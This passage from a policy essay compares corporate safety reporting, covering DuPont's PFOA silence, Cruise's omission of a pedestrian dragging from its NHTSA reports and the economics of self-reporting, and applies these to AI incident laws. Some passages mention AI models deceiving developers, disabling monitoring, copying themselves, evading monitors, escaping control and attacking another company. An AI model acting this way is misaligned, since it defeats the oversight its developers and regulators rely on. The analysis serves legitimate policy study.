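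DuPont's next failure to report is hard to explain as carelessness. Within a month of the complaint, it received blood results for twelve people who lived near the plant. Their blood contained between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion of PFOA, compared with about 5 for the average American. DuPont did not send EPA the results, so Bilott did, and the agency filed a second complaint in December.

During settlement talks, DuPont gave EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA already had most of the contents, but it found three studies in which rats had inhaled related chemicals, and it thought DuPont should have reported all three studies in 1997.

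| Finding | When DuPont had it | When EPA got it | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA passing from mother to fetus | June 1981 | March 2001 | Bilott |
| Drinking water above DuPont's guideline | 1991 at the latest | March 2001 | Bilott |
| Three rat inhalation studies | July and August 1997 | December 2004 or January 2005 | DuPont, in settlement talks |
| PFOA in the blood of twelve residents | By August 5, 2004 | September 15, 2004 | Bilott |

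### From $183.8 million to $10.25 million

The law allowed a penalty for every day of silence. For the 1981 blood tests alone, EPA counted 5,709 days at $25,000 and another 1,495 at $27,500, after an adjustment for inflation. The total was $183,837,500. The agency's lawyers then worked out what they might lose in court:

- If the judge found that DuPont's silence had not directly disrupted EPA's work on risk, the agency's penalty policy would divide the sum by thirty, leaving about $6.1 million.
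- If the judge counted only the last five years before the complaint, because of the statute of limitations, the maximum would be about $16.6 million.
- If the judge held that the time limit had run out altogether, EPA would get nothing for the blood tests.

If DuPont had won on both of the first two points, the same calculation would have left about $550,000. EPA thought it would have won on the time limit, since each day of silence arguably renewed the violation. But there was a real risk that EPA would lose, and that risk favours a company that hides something well, because the time limit may have run out on more of the offence by the time anyone finds out.

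DuPont settled on December 14, 2005, for $16.5 million. The settlement included a $10.25 million penalty, which according to EPA (2005) was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained under a federal environmental statute. Of the other $6.25 million, $5 million went to studying whether nine of DuPont's products break down into PFOA, and $1.25 million went to safer chemistry in local schools.

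DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). DuPont's interpretation is at least arguable for the water results, given the state of EPA's guidance.

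The New York Times Magazine reported in 2016 that products made with PFOA earned DuPont about $1 billion a year in profit. At that rate, the whole settlement equaled about six days' profit from those products.

### Did the duty fail?

DuPont did not report its findings on PFOA for twenty years, despite a statutory duty, a voluntary audit and a direct request. During that time, people near the plant kept drinking contaminated water. A later health study of those residents found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including two cancers. EPA could have investigated the chemical much earlier if it had known about the company's blood tests.

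No statute had required the tobacco companies to hand over their nicotine research in 1963, but DuPont's failure to report the blood tests was itself an alleged violation of section 8(e). Once Bilott had the papers, EPA could therefore bring a case without proving that PFOA had made anyone ill. EPA also said that reports from other companies increased significantly after it filed the first complaint. It had a motive to say so, since it was defending the settlement at the time, but the claim is plausible.

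Companies have also submitted a great deal of information under the duty without any lawsuit. EPA received 25,222 initial notices between 1977 and mid-December 2025, including those from the audit programme. Many companies told the agency their findings had led them to warn workers, change labels, or stop making or using a chemical, at least temporarily.

The best example is PFOS, a close relative of PFOA that was once common in stain repellents. Auer and colleagues, writing for an association of former EPA staff, say that notices under section 8(e) brought it to the agency's attention in the late 1990s. Its US manufacturer, 3M, then agreed to phase it out, and EPA restricted some 270 related chemicals. 3M later had to deal with EPA over possible reporting violations of its own, so even this success may have come late.

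Somebody also has to read the reports. In October 2025 EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices, over five years' worth at the current rate of about 550 a year, and had flagged 920 of them as of high interest. EPA credited the Trump administration with the improvement, so it had some reason to make the earlier neglect look bad. But outsiders did not have to wait for EPA's staff to read notices that contained no confidential business information, because the agency publishes those automatically. California's AI incident reports are confidential, so if Cal OES overlooks one, outsiders are unlikely to notice.

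SB 53 leaves AI developers to decide whether a model's deception is dangerous enough to report, much as DuPont decided whether to report its PFOA findings. DuPont's decisions came to light through a lawsuit over a farmer's cattle. If California's suit against OpenAI reaches discovery, the state's lawyers may likewise learn whether the company withheld anything that SB 53 required it to report.

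## Cruise's incomplete crash report and the federal crash-reporting order

Section 8(e) left DuPont to decide whether a finding was alarming enough to report. Companies that make or run automated vehicles have less discretion. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required them to report crashes based on plain facts, such as whether anyone went to hospital. This is the closest precedent for the AI laws, because NHTSA imposed the duty on a new AI technology before that technology had a long record of harming people. In 2023, however, the robotaxi company Cruise reported a crash on time but omitted the most serious part.

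### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version of an order first issued in June 2021. It covers automated driving systems, like those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed at the same time but require the driver to pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a carmaker can't avoid reporting on the grounds that its system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

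The deadline starts when a company has notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it hasn't verified the facts. This gives companies less room for delay than the "reasonable belief" standard that starts the deadline in New York and Illinois.

| Type of crash | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day, update on the tenth | Report within five days |
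| An airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing, but nothing worse happens | Report within five days | The same, but towing counts only for automated driving systems |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report | Monthly report, with an exception for some minor damage |

The five-day deadline for less serious crashes dates from May 2023 (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment followed speculation that the new administration would repeal the order (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*).

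NHTSA explained the longer deadline in its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a request to renew the paperwork approval behind the order. The one-day rule had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. That is a reasonable argument for allowing five days. Most of the 14 public comments on the renewal supported keeping the order. NHTSA left it unchanged in 2026, and it runs until April 2028.

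NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of what happened.

### The crash and the people who knew about it

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, and its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour.

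Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials. The firm says in its report, which Cruise (2024) made public, that it reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It asked who knew what and when, a question METR had agreed not to ask at OpenAI.

A Cruise engineering director worked out from the car's data that it had probably moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where it was discussed. Senior leaders then considered correcting the company's public statement and decided not to. One employee wrote that they were leaning "towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Press staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

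Early news reports blamed Cruise for the whole accident without mentioning the Nissan, and the company was right to object. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders focused almost entirely on correcting that story.

### What Cruise told officials

Cruise's staff planned to play officials a 45-second video from the car's cameras and wait for questions. They did not plan to bring up the dragging.

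| Who | When | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, by video call | October 3, 10:30 a.m. | Nothing, because the video kept failing; Cruise sent a full copy at 1:40 p.m. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | October 3, 11:30 a.m. | Nothing, according to the DMV, though most Cruise participants said they played the full video; Cruise supplied a copy on October 13 |
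| California Public Utilities Commission, by phone | October 3, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing; Cruise supplied the video on October 19 |
| NHTSA, first written report | October 3, 2:37 p.m. | Nothing |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | October 3, 3:30 p.m. | The video worked, officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes |
| NHTSA, second written report | October 10 or 11 | Nothing; Cruise wrote that it had no updates |
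| NHTSA, third written report | November 3 | Cruise described the dragging |

NHTSA's form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so leaving out the dragging is hard to defend as a misreading. A paralegal wrote the first two reports and told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first. But the deputy general counsel who had to approve that report did know. According to a colleague's notes, she had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" that morning. Staff edited the draft to say that the Nissan had "deflected" the woman instead of "launching" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

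Under the current rules, Cruise would have had until October 7 to file its first report. The extra time would probably not have helped, because the paralegal asked colleagues for updates before the second report and still did not include the dragging.

The omission came to light in several ways. NHTSA had the full video almost an hour before it received the first written report. An official later told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging from the video. Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told a *Forbes* reporter about the dragging the day after the three city departments watched the video, and *Forbes* published the story on October 6. The DMV said it had learned of the second movement from another government agency.

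Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to deceive anyone. It reasoned that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV probably would not have sent the video to NHTSA the same day. This is a good argument about the meetings, though some employees later said colleagues had been relieved that the DMV "didn't notice". It is less convincing about the written reports, which Cruise left uncorrected for a month.

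Quinn Emanuel's investigation also had limits, since the firm did not interview any of the officials and its clients were the companies under investigation. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but says nothing about GM's. This gap is significant because GM urged Cruise to mention the dragging in the third report.

Federal prosecutors later charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Cruise admitted the charge in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on pursuing a charge as long as the company meets certain conditions (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission is weaker evidence than a verdict, because a company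 may accept such a deal to avoid a trial, but it goes well beyond what Cruise's own law firm had found ten months earlier.

### $2 million in fines and a lost permit

Cruise paid $500,000 under that agreement. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024. NHTSA did not explain how it reached that figure, but the law counts each day of a violation separately. If each of the two incomplete reports counted as one violation a day until November 3, the current maximum of $27,874 a day would come to about $1.5 million. DuPont's theoretical penalty was far larger because it stayed silent for decades. Daily fines therefore add up to little when someone discovers an omission quickly, even if it was serious.

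The DMV acted much sooner, suspending Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California on October 24, 2023, twenty-two days after the crash. The suspension took effect immediately, and the DMV did not have to go to court first. Within days Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and it then recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles. In December it cut 24 per cent of its staff. Eleven employees who had some involvement in the briefings left the company. By January GM had installed new managers and scaled back its plans for driverless cars, according to Fortune (2024).

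Nobody has published a figure for the cost of the suspension alone, but losing a whole line of business, even temporarily, was clearly worse for Cruise than paying $2 million. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition as its reasons.

The DMV also suspended the permits because it considered the cars unsafe, and it might have suspended them even if Cruise had been candid. But it gave the omission as a separate ground, because officials who don't know what a car did can't judge whether it is safe.

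Cruise was not candid at first, even though it risked losing its permit. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices the morning after the crash for a previously arranged meeting about expanding its fleet in San Francisco. A company hoping for a regulator's approval has a reason to emphasise the other driver's mistakes. The threat of losing a permit encourages honesty only if the company expects officials to discover what it left out.

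### What the reports have achieved

The order now names 106 companies. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year, including roughly 450 updates, and estimates that preparing them will cost the industry about $2.4 million a year in staff time. It gives no running total since 2021. The agency reviews most reports in about 15 minutes.

NHTSA calls the order a primary source of information about possible defects in these systems. Before 2021, carmakers had to report a death only if someone had already claimed that a defect caused it, and their quarterly reports did not identify vehicles with automation. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after it received four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency probably would not have spotted that pattern as easily under the old system.

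The Cruise investigation is a weaker example. NHTSA opened it on October 16, 2023, citing four incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. The recall corrected the behaviour that Cruise had left out of its first two reports, so the video probably contributed more to the recall than the reports did.

NHTSA also investigates crashes it hears about in other ways. In June 2026 a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA announced an investigation three days later, before Tesla's report was due. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) counts nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, five years before the order.

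The data are poor for comparing companies. A robotaxi operator monitors its fleet closely and learns of almost every bump, while a carmaker may learn of a crash only if the car transmits data or somebody complains. A carmaker with better data will therefore appear to have more crashes. The order also does not collect each fleet's total mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA did require Cruise to report its miles by zip code every 90 days under the consent order. NHTSA also warns that some totals count a crash more than once because several companies reported it, though the 2025 amendment should reduce this double counting.

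Redaction is another weakness. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal filings listed three more deadly crashes with one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems in use. They questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records. A reader can learn that somebody died, but perhaps not how. The public will get even less information from California's AI incident reports.

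### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of those reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA (2025)).

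NHTSA followed up that autumn with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). More than a year later, the agency does not appear to have published a finding or announced a penalty, so Tesla's explanation remains untested in public.

NHTSA could detect the delay because every report includes the date of the crash. It could not have detected Cruise's omission from the report alone, because nothing in a misleading narrative shows what is missing. A crash that a company never reports is even harder to find, unless the police, a victim or a journalist mentions it.

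NHTSA can demand more than a company volunteers when it has doubts. In September 2026, it questioned Tesla about the safety certification of its new robotaxi, the Cybercab (*Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The order required a Tesla officer to swear that the company had searched its files diligently and that its answers and documents were complete. Anyone who falsifies or withholds information may face up to 15 years in prison. NHTSA issued the order under the same statute as the crash-reporting order. Neither Cal OES nor the EU's AI Office can demand sworn answers.

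### What an incident inside an AI laboratory lacks

Cruise's car hit the woman on a public street, where bystanders filmed it. A contractor who reached the scene saw a trail of blood behind the car. Before 7 a.m., a Cruise engineer warned colleagues that outsiders could tell the car had dragged her by comparing footage from before the impact with a social media video showing where the car stopped. An AI company's test environment has no bystanders, so if a model disables its own monitoring there, the company's employees may be the only witnesses.

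The police also controlled the scene. Cruise could not move the car without their permission, and it gave them a short video in return for their not impounding the car. After an incident at an AI company, nobody from outside comes to secure the records.

AI companies have records comparable to Cruise's video. OpenAI had kept the messages and written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which are in some ways more revealing than camera footage. But METR's investigators needed weeks and a great deal of computing to analyse those records, whereas the city officials understood Cruise's video within minutes. NHTSA also already knew about the crash, so it could ask for the video the next morning.

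People outside Cruise knew about the crash because a woman was injured. Rescuers had to free her from under the car and take her to hospital, and the fire department announced the rescue before Cruise had filed anything. A break-in at another company also has a victim that may notice it, but a model that deceives its developer, or copies itself onto the developer's own computers, may have no outside victim until much later.

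California, New York and Illinois do not license frontier models, so their officials have no permit to suspend. New York's disclosure statement is the closest equivalent, but the penalty for not filing one is small. The European Commission can order a model off the market, which would be a serious threat to a company that depends on selling it, but there would be nothing to withdraw if the company never meant to release the model and used it only for research.

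## When a company has reason to report against itself

Cruise left the dragging out of its reports even though it risked losing its permit, and DuPont stayed silent about its blood tests even though the law allowed a penalty for every day of silence. Both decisions may have been rational. A company that considers only cost will report against itself if reporting costs less than the loss it expects from silence. That expected loss may be small if the company is unlikely to be caught.

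### A simple inequality

Such a company reports when

R < p(F + E)

R is the cost of reporting, including lawyers, a delayed product, lost customers and any action officials take in response. The chance that someone discovers a failure to report is p, and F is the fine for that failure. E is all the other damage from getting caught, such as lawsuits, a suspended permit or the loss of customers' trust.

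Suppose that reporting an incident would cost an AI developer $50 million, and that its managers think they have a 10 per cent chance of getting caught if they say nothing. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Reporting is cheaper only if getting caught would cost more than $500 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the other costs of getting caught would have to exceed $499 million. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. A 10 per cent chance of paying that costs $150 million on average, so the fine alone would make reporting cheaper.

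| Chance of getting caught | Fine | Other damage needed before reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | More than $499 million |
| 10% | $100 million | More than $400 million |
| 50% | $1 million | More than $99 million |
| 10% | $1.5 billion | None |
| 2% | $1.5 billion | More than $1 billion |

Raising the chance of detection in California from 10 to 50 per cent would change the result more than multiplying the state's fine by a hundred. Even the EU's fine is not enough by itself if a company thinks it has only a 2 per cent chance of getting caught. The EU figure is also a maximum, and regulators often settle for far less, as the EPA did with DuPont.

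The inequality ignores delay, which weakens a company's reason to report, because at 7 per cent interest a $500 million loss twenty years away is worth about $129 million today. It also ignores professional norms. Many engineers would report a danger because they think it right, and some would resign if their employer refused to report it.

It also treats the company as one person. The managers who decide whether to report may be the ones who made the mistake, and they may lose their jobs over a report that would save the shareholders money. Fear of personal liability may stop a manager from admitting an old mistake, but it may also stop them from signing a false report about it. Angelucci and Han note that schemes rewarding companies for reporting themselves often shield the employees involved too. That makes reports easier to get but lets some wrongdoers off.

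### A discount for confessing

The inequality is a rough version of a condition in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In the paper's basic model, an authority examines people at random, punishes any it finds to have broken the law, and offers a lower penalty to anyone who confesses beforehand. If the full penalty is $10 million and the authority catches one violator in ten, a violator who cares only about money will confess as long as the penalty for confessing is no more than $1 million.

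The discount need not encourage anyone to break the law, because a person deciding whether to do so expects to lose $1 million either way. The authority saves the cost of examining people who confess. It can also threaten silent violators with prison at little cost, since in the model every guilty person confesses and none goes to prison.

In practice, violators often keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts for reporting were often too small, given how many violators escape punishment. They also suggested that violators may underestimate the risk of punishment or not realise that they have broken the law, and that some may know that they in particular are unlikely to be caught.

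An AI developer could easily stay silent for any of these reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving each other notes but didn't understand what the notes meant. When a model misbehaves only on the developer's own computers, the developer also knows better than any official how unlikely outsiders are to find out.

Offering lower penalties for self-reporting is harder to apply to AI because the state controls only part of the cost of reporting. A critical safety incident is not in itself an offence under California's SB 53, so there is no fine to reduce. Most of the cost comes from customers, investors and plaintiffs, and California can't make them lenient. The state could promise a lower penalty to a company that reports breaking its own framework, but SB 53 does not appear to do this.

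Any reduction in penalty for self-reporting should depend on when the company reports. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a confession deserves a large reduction when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have plenty. By that reasoning, a developer that reports an escape nobody else has noticed should get a much larger reduction than one that comes forward after the victim has gone public.

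### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company can also avoid reporting bad news by never looking for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a company that does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the company will publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because a silent company may not have run the test. If disclosure is mandatory, the company must publish either result.

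An invented example shows the effect. Suppose good and bad results are equally likely, and compare the company's profit with what it would earn if customers assumed its product was of average risk:

| | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Test gives a good result | $60 million more | $60 million more |
| Test gives a bad result | $10 million less, because the company stays silent and customers are suspicious | $40 million less |
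| No test | $10 million less, for the same reason | No change |
| Average gain from testing | $35 million | $10 million |

If the test costs $20 million, the company will run it under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure. A duty to disclose makes a bad result more expensive for the company. It also removes a reason to test, because customers no longer suspect a company that reports no test of hiding a bad result.

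Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Customers learn about the bad results that companies find if disclosure is mandatory, but companies run more tests and publish more good results if it is voluntary.

The conclusion may not fully apply to AI, because the people in the model are customers deciding whether to buy something, while an AI disaster may kill people who never used the product. The model also leaves out a developer's chance to fix a danger before release, which may be the greatest benefit of testing an AI system. A law that discourages testing is therefore worse than the model suggests.

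In the model, the difference between the two rules would disappear under strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers would know they would be compensated, so a bad result would not put them off. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the disasters the AI laws are about.

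Even this case for mandatory disclosure assumes that the state has some chance of discovering what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell say the state can do this better than a private auditor because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, so their disclosure law already depends on two of the powers that make discovery effective.

### Making ignorance less attractive

Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem in AI law. If a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use have this flaw, because each company chooses its own tests.

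Nobody appears to have shown that SB 53 has reduced testing. Developers also have other reasons to test, since they want their products to work and many of their staff worry about catastrophic risk. The incentive to avoid testing probably matters most for optional, expensive tests just before a release.

The most direct remedy is to require particular tests. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose could not discourage testing if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies tested. In practice, testing rules have gaps. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress stands up to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A list of AI tests would have similar gaps and go out of date faster, so a legislature would do better to name the dangers and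 let an agency update the tests.

Required tests would also make it more revealing when a company doesn't publish its results. Economists have long argued that if everyone knows a company has a result, customers will assume the worst when it doesn't publish. The company with the best result therefore publishes first, then the next best, until only the worst is silent. Polinsky and Shavell explain that this process fails when some companies have not tested, because companies with bad results can hide among them.

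A developer that had to report every quarter which dangers it had tested for would also have to disclose if it had tested for none. According to Arnold and Llerena, evaluators such as METR argue that regular reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a release.

Outside auditors could check whether a company had skipped an obvious test if the law let them look beyond the company's own promises. Illinois's audit does not clearly allow this. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies submit anonymised and combined reports, so that no company is worse off for having looked harder for problems than its competitors.

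### What polluters reported about themselves

The best field evidence comes from EPA's Audit Policy, which since 1995 has offered lower fines to companies that report their own environmental violations. It is separate from the 1991 deal that DuPont joined. EPA waives the punitive part of the fine if a company finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days without prompting, corrects it within 60 days and meets some other conditions. If the company found the violation another way, EPA waives 75 per cent of that part. The company may still have to pay back what it gained by breaking the law.

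*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Its review of the few earlier studies found that companies were most likely to come forward when they feared getting caught, for instance after a recent inspection or prosecution. The inequality predicts this, though studies don't all agree on the effect of inspections.

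In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a later version of the work, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether facilities that disclosed violations behaved better afterward. They matched 688 of these facilities with others in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement, for a sample of 19,986 facilities. They followed each one from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

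Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, fell by 20 per cent at the facilities that had disclosed, compared with the others. That was about 0.35 fewer releases a year, when the average had been 1.7. EPA and state inspectors also visited the disclosing facilities 17 per cent less often.

Both changes were concentrated at facilities with clean records, where releases and inspections each fell by 23 per cent. Toffel and Short found no clear change in either at facilities with recent violations, so encouraging companies to check themselves seems to have helped mainly those that were already complying.

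The matching makes this fairly strong evidence, but the study was not an experiment. A facility may have disclosed because a new manager had already decided to clean it up, in which case the disclosure itself would explain little of the improvement. The figures for toxic releases also came from the facilities' own reports. The final version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also found that facilities complied better with the law after disclosing.

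Less encouragingly, companies used the policy mostly to disclose faults in reporting or record-keeping. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reports that such faults made up 91.5 per cent of the violations companies disclosed but only 17.0 per cent of those EPA found by its usual methods. In one batch of 600 disclosed violations that EPA publicised, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had not told local fire departments and state agencies about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

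A missing notice can be serious, especially for a firefighter who doesn't know that a building contains acid. But Pfaff and colleagues also compared the fines EPA proposed before any discount, and these too suggested that the disclosed violations were relatively minor. This may be partly because the policy offers no relief for violations that caused serious harm, so the companies responsible for them had the least to gain from disclosing.

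If California widened its reporting duty, Cal OES might likewise receive many reports of small failures and few of large ones. The number of reports would then be a poor measure of whether the law was working.

### Candour in private or scrutiny in public

Companies also avoid checking themselves because a written finding can become evidence. Pfaff and colleagues describe how it might get out: an angry employee leaks it, a court orders a loyal one to testify, or an opponent in a later lawsuit demands the file. Testing therefore tells the company what it would have to report, but also makes it more likely that others will find out about the problem.

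The brewer Coors became the standard example of why a company might hesitate to report itself. It paid for a study of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. When Coors told the state, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for a problem it would probably never have found itself.

Many states responded with laws to protect companies that audited themselves. By August 2001, EPA listed 26 states that kept audit documents out of court, gave companies immunity for what they disclosed, or did both. EPA thought some of these laws went much too far and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that passed them. It had good reason to worry about secrecy, since a broad audit privilege would have strengthened claims of confidentiality like those tobacco companies made for their scientific papers.

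Aviation shows how confidentiality can encourage reporting. Since 1975, US pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim. They also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from legal discovery. Physicians may not act as they say they would, but concern about discovery is evidently common.

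The railways copied the aviation system, with NASA again handling the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join readily either, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, since a reader could often guess which of a handful of companies a report came from. A channel for individual engineers looks more promising, because an engineer who has seen a near miss may want to report it even if the company does not.

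Mandatory reports to law enforcers can work too. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting even when thieves had stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

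Secrecy lowers R, what a company loses by reporting, but it can also lower p. A victim or a journalist can notice that an incident is missing from a published list. If officials keep every report secret, only they can notice the gap, and they may not know that the incident happened. Outsiders may also understand a published report better than the office that receives it, a benefit that the inequality leaves out.

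A sensible compromise would treat near misses and harmful incidents differently. Officials could keep near-miss reports confidential and promise not to punish a company for an honest one, since a near miss injures nobody and is useful mainly as a warning. If a model has entered somebody else's systems, the public should learn promptly which company was responsible and roughly what happened, but technical details that would help an attacker could be released later. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies accountable, and this would be one way to divide them.

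Any protection should cover the report but not the facts in it. If reporting an incident kept the underlying emails and test results out of court, a company could file a report to hide them. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but this does not appear to stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own files.

### Statements that lawyers can test later

The best argument for reporting duties is that they create a dated, written record of a company's position. Prosecutors in the Cruise case could compare the company's reports with what its employees knew when it filed them. Without the reports, they would have had to rely on conflicting memories of video calls.

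Suppose that in March a developer sends California a summary saying its internal tests found no material risk of a model escaping control. In September, a model escapes. The Attorney General can then ask for the tests, the names of the people who wrote the summary, and any message in which someone disagreed. If an engineer had warned in February that the model was already evading its monitors, the summary could be evidence of deception. If the developer had said nothing in March, the warning would still be damaging, but it would not contradict an official statement.

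Lawyers could also use the reports to decide where to look. Quarterly summaries would be a much cruder guide than the indexes Minnesota won from the tobacco companies, but they would show which assessments a company said it had made, and a sudden change in wording from one to the next would suggest a month to investigate.

Regular statements also make a lie harder to maintain. A company that hides a problem once may need only a few people to keep quiet. If it must report every three months, new employees have to draft and check the text, and each of them may object, resign or call a regulator. Each false report raises the chance of discovery and adds another statement for which the company could be fined.

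Company lawyers understand this, and they will try to make each statement too vague for later evidence to contradict. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear litigation may also deliberately keep fewer records of their incidents. A developer that has deleted its February messages runs little risk of being contradicted about its March summary. The law could prevent this by requiring developers to keep such messages, as it requires cigarette makers to keep their health documents.
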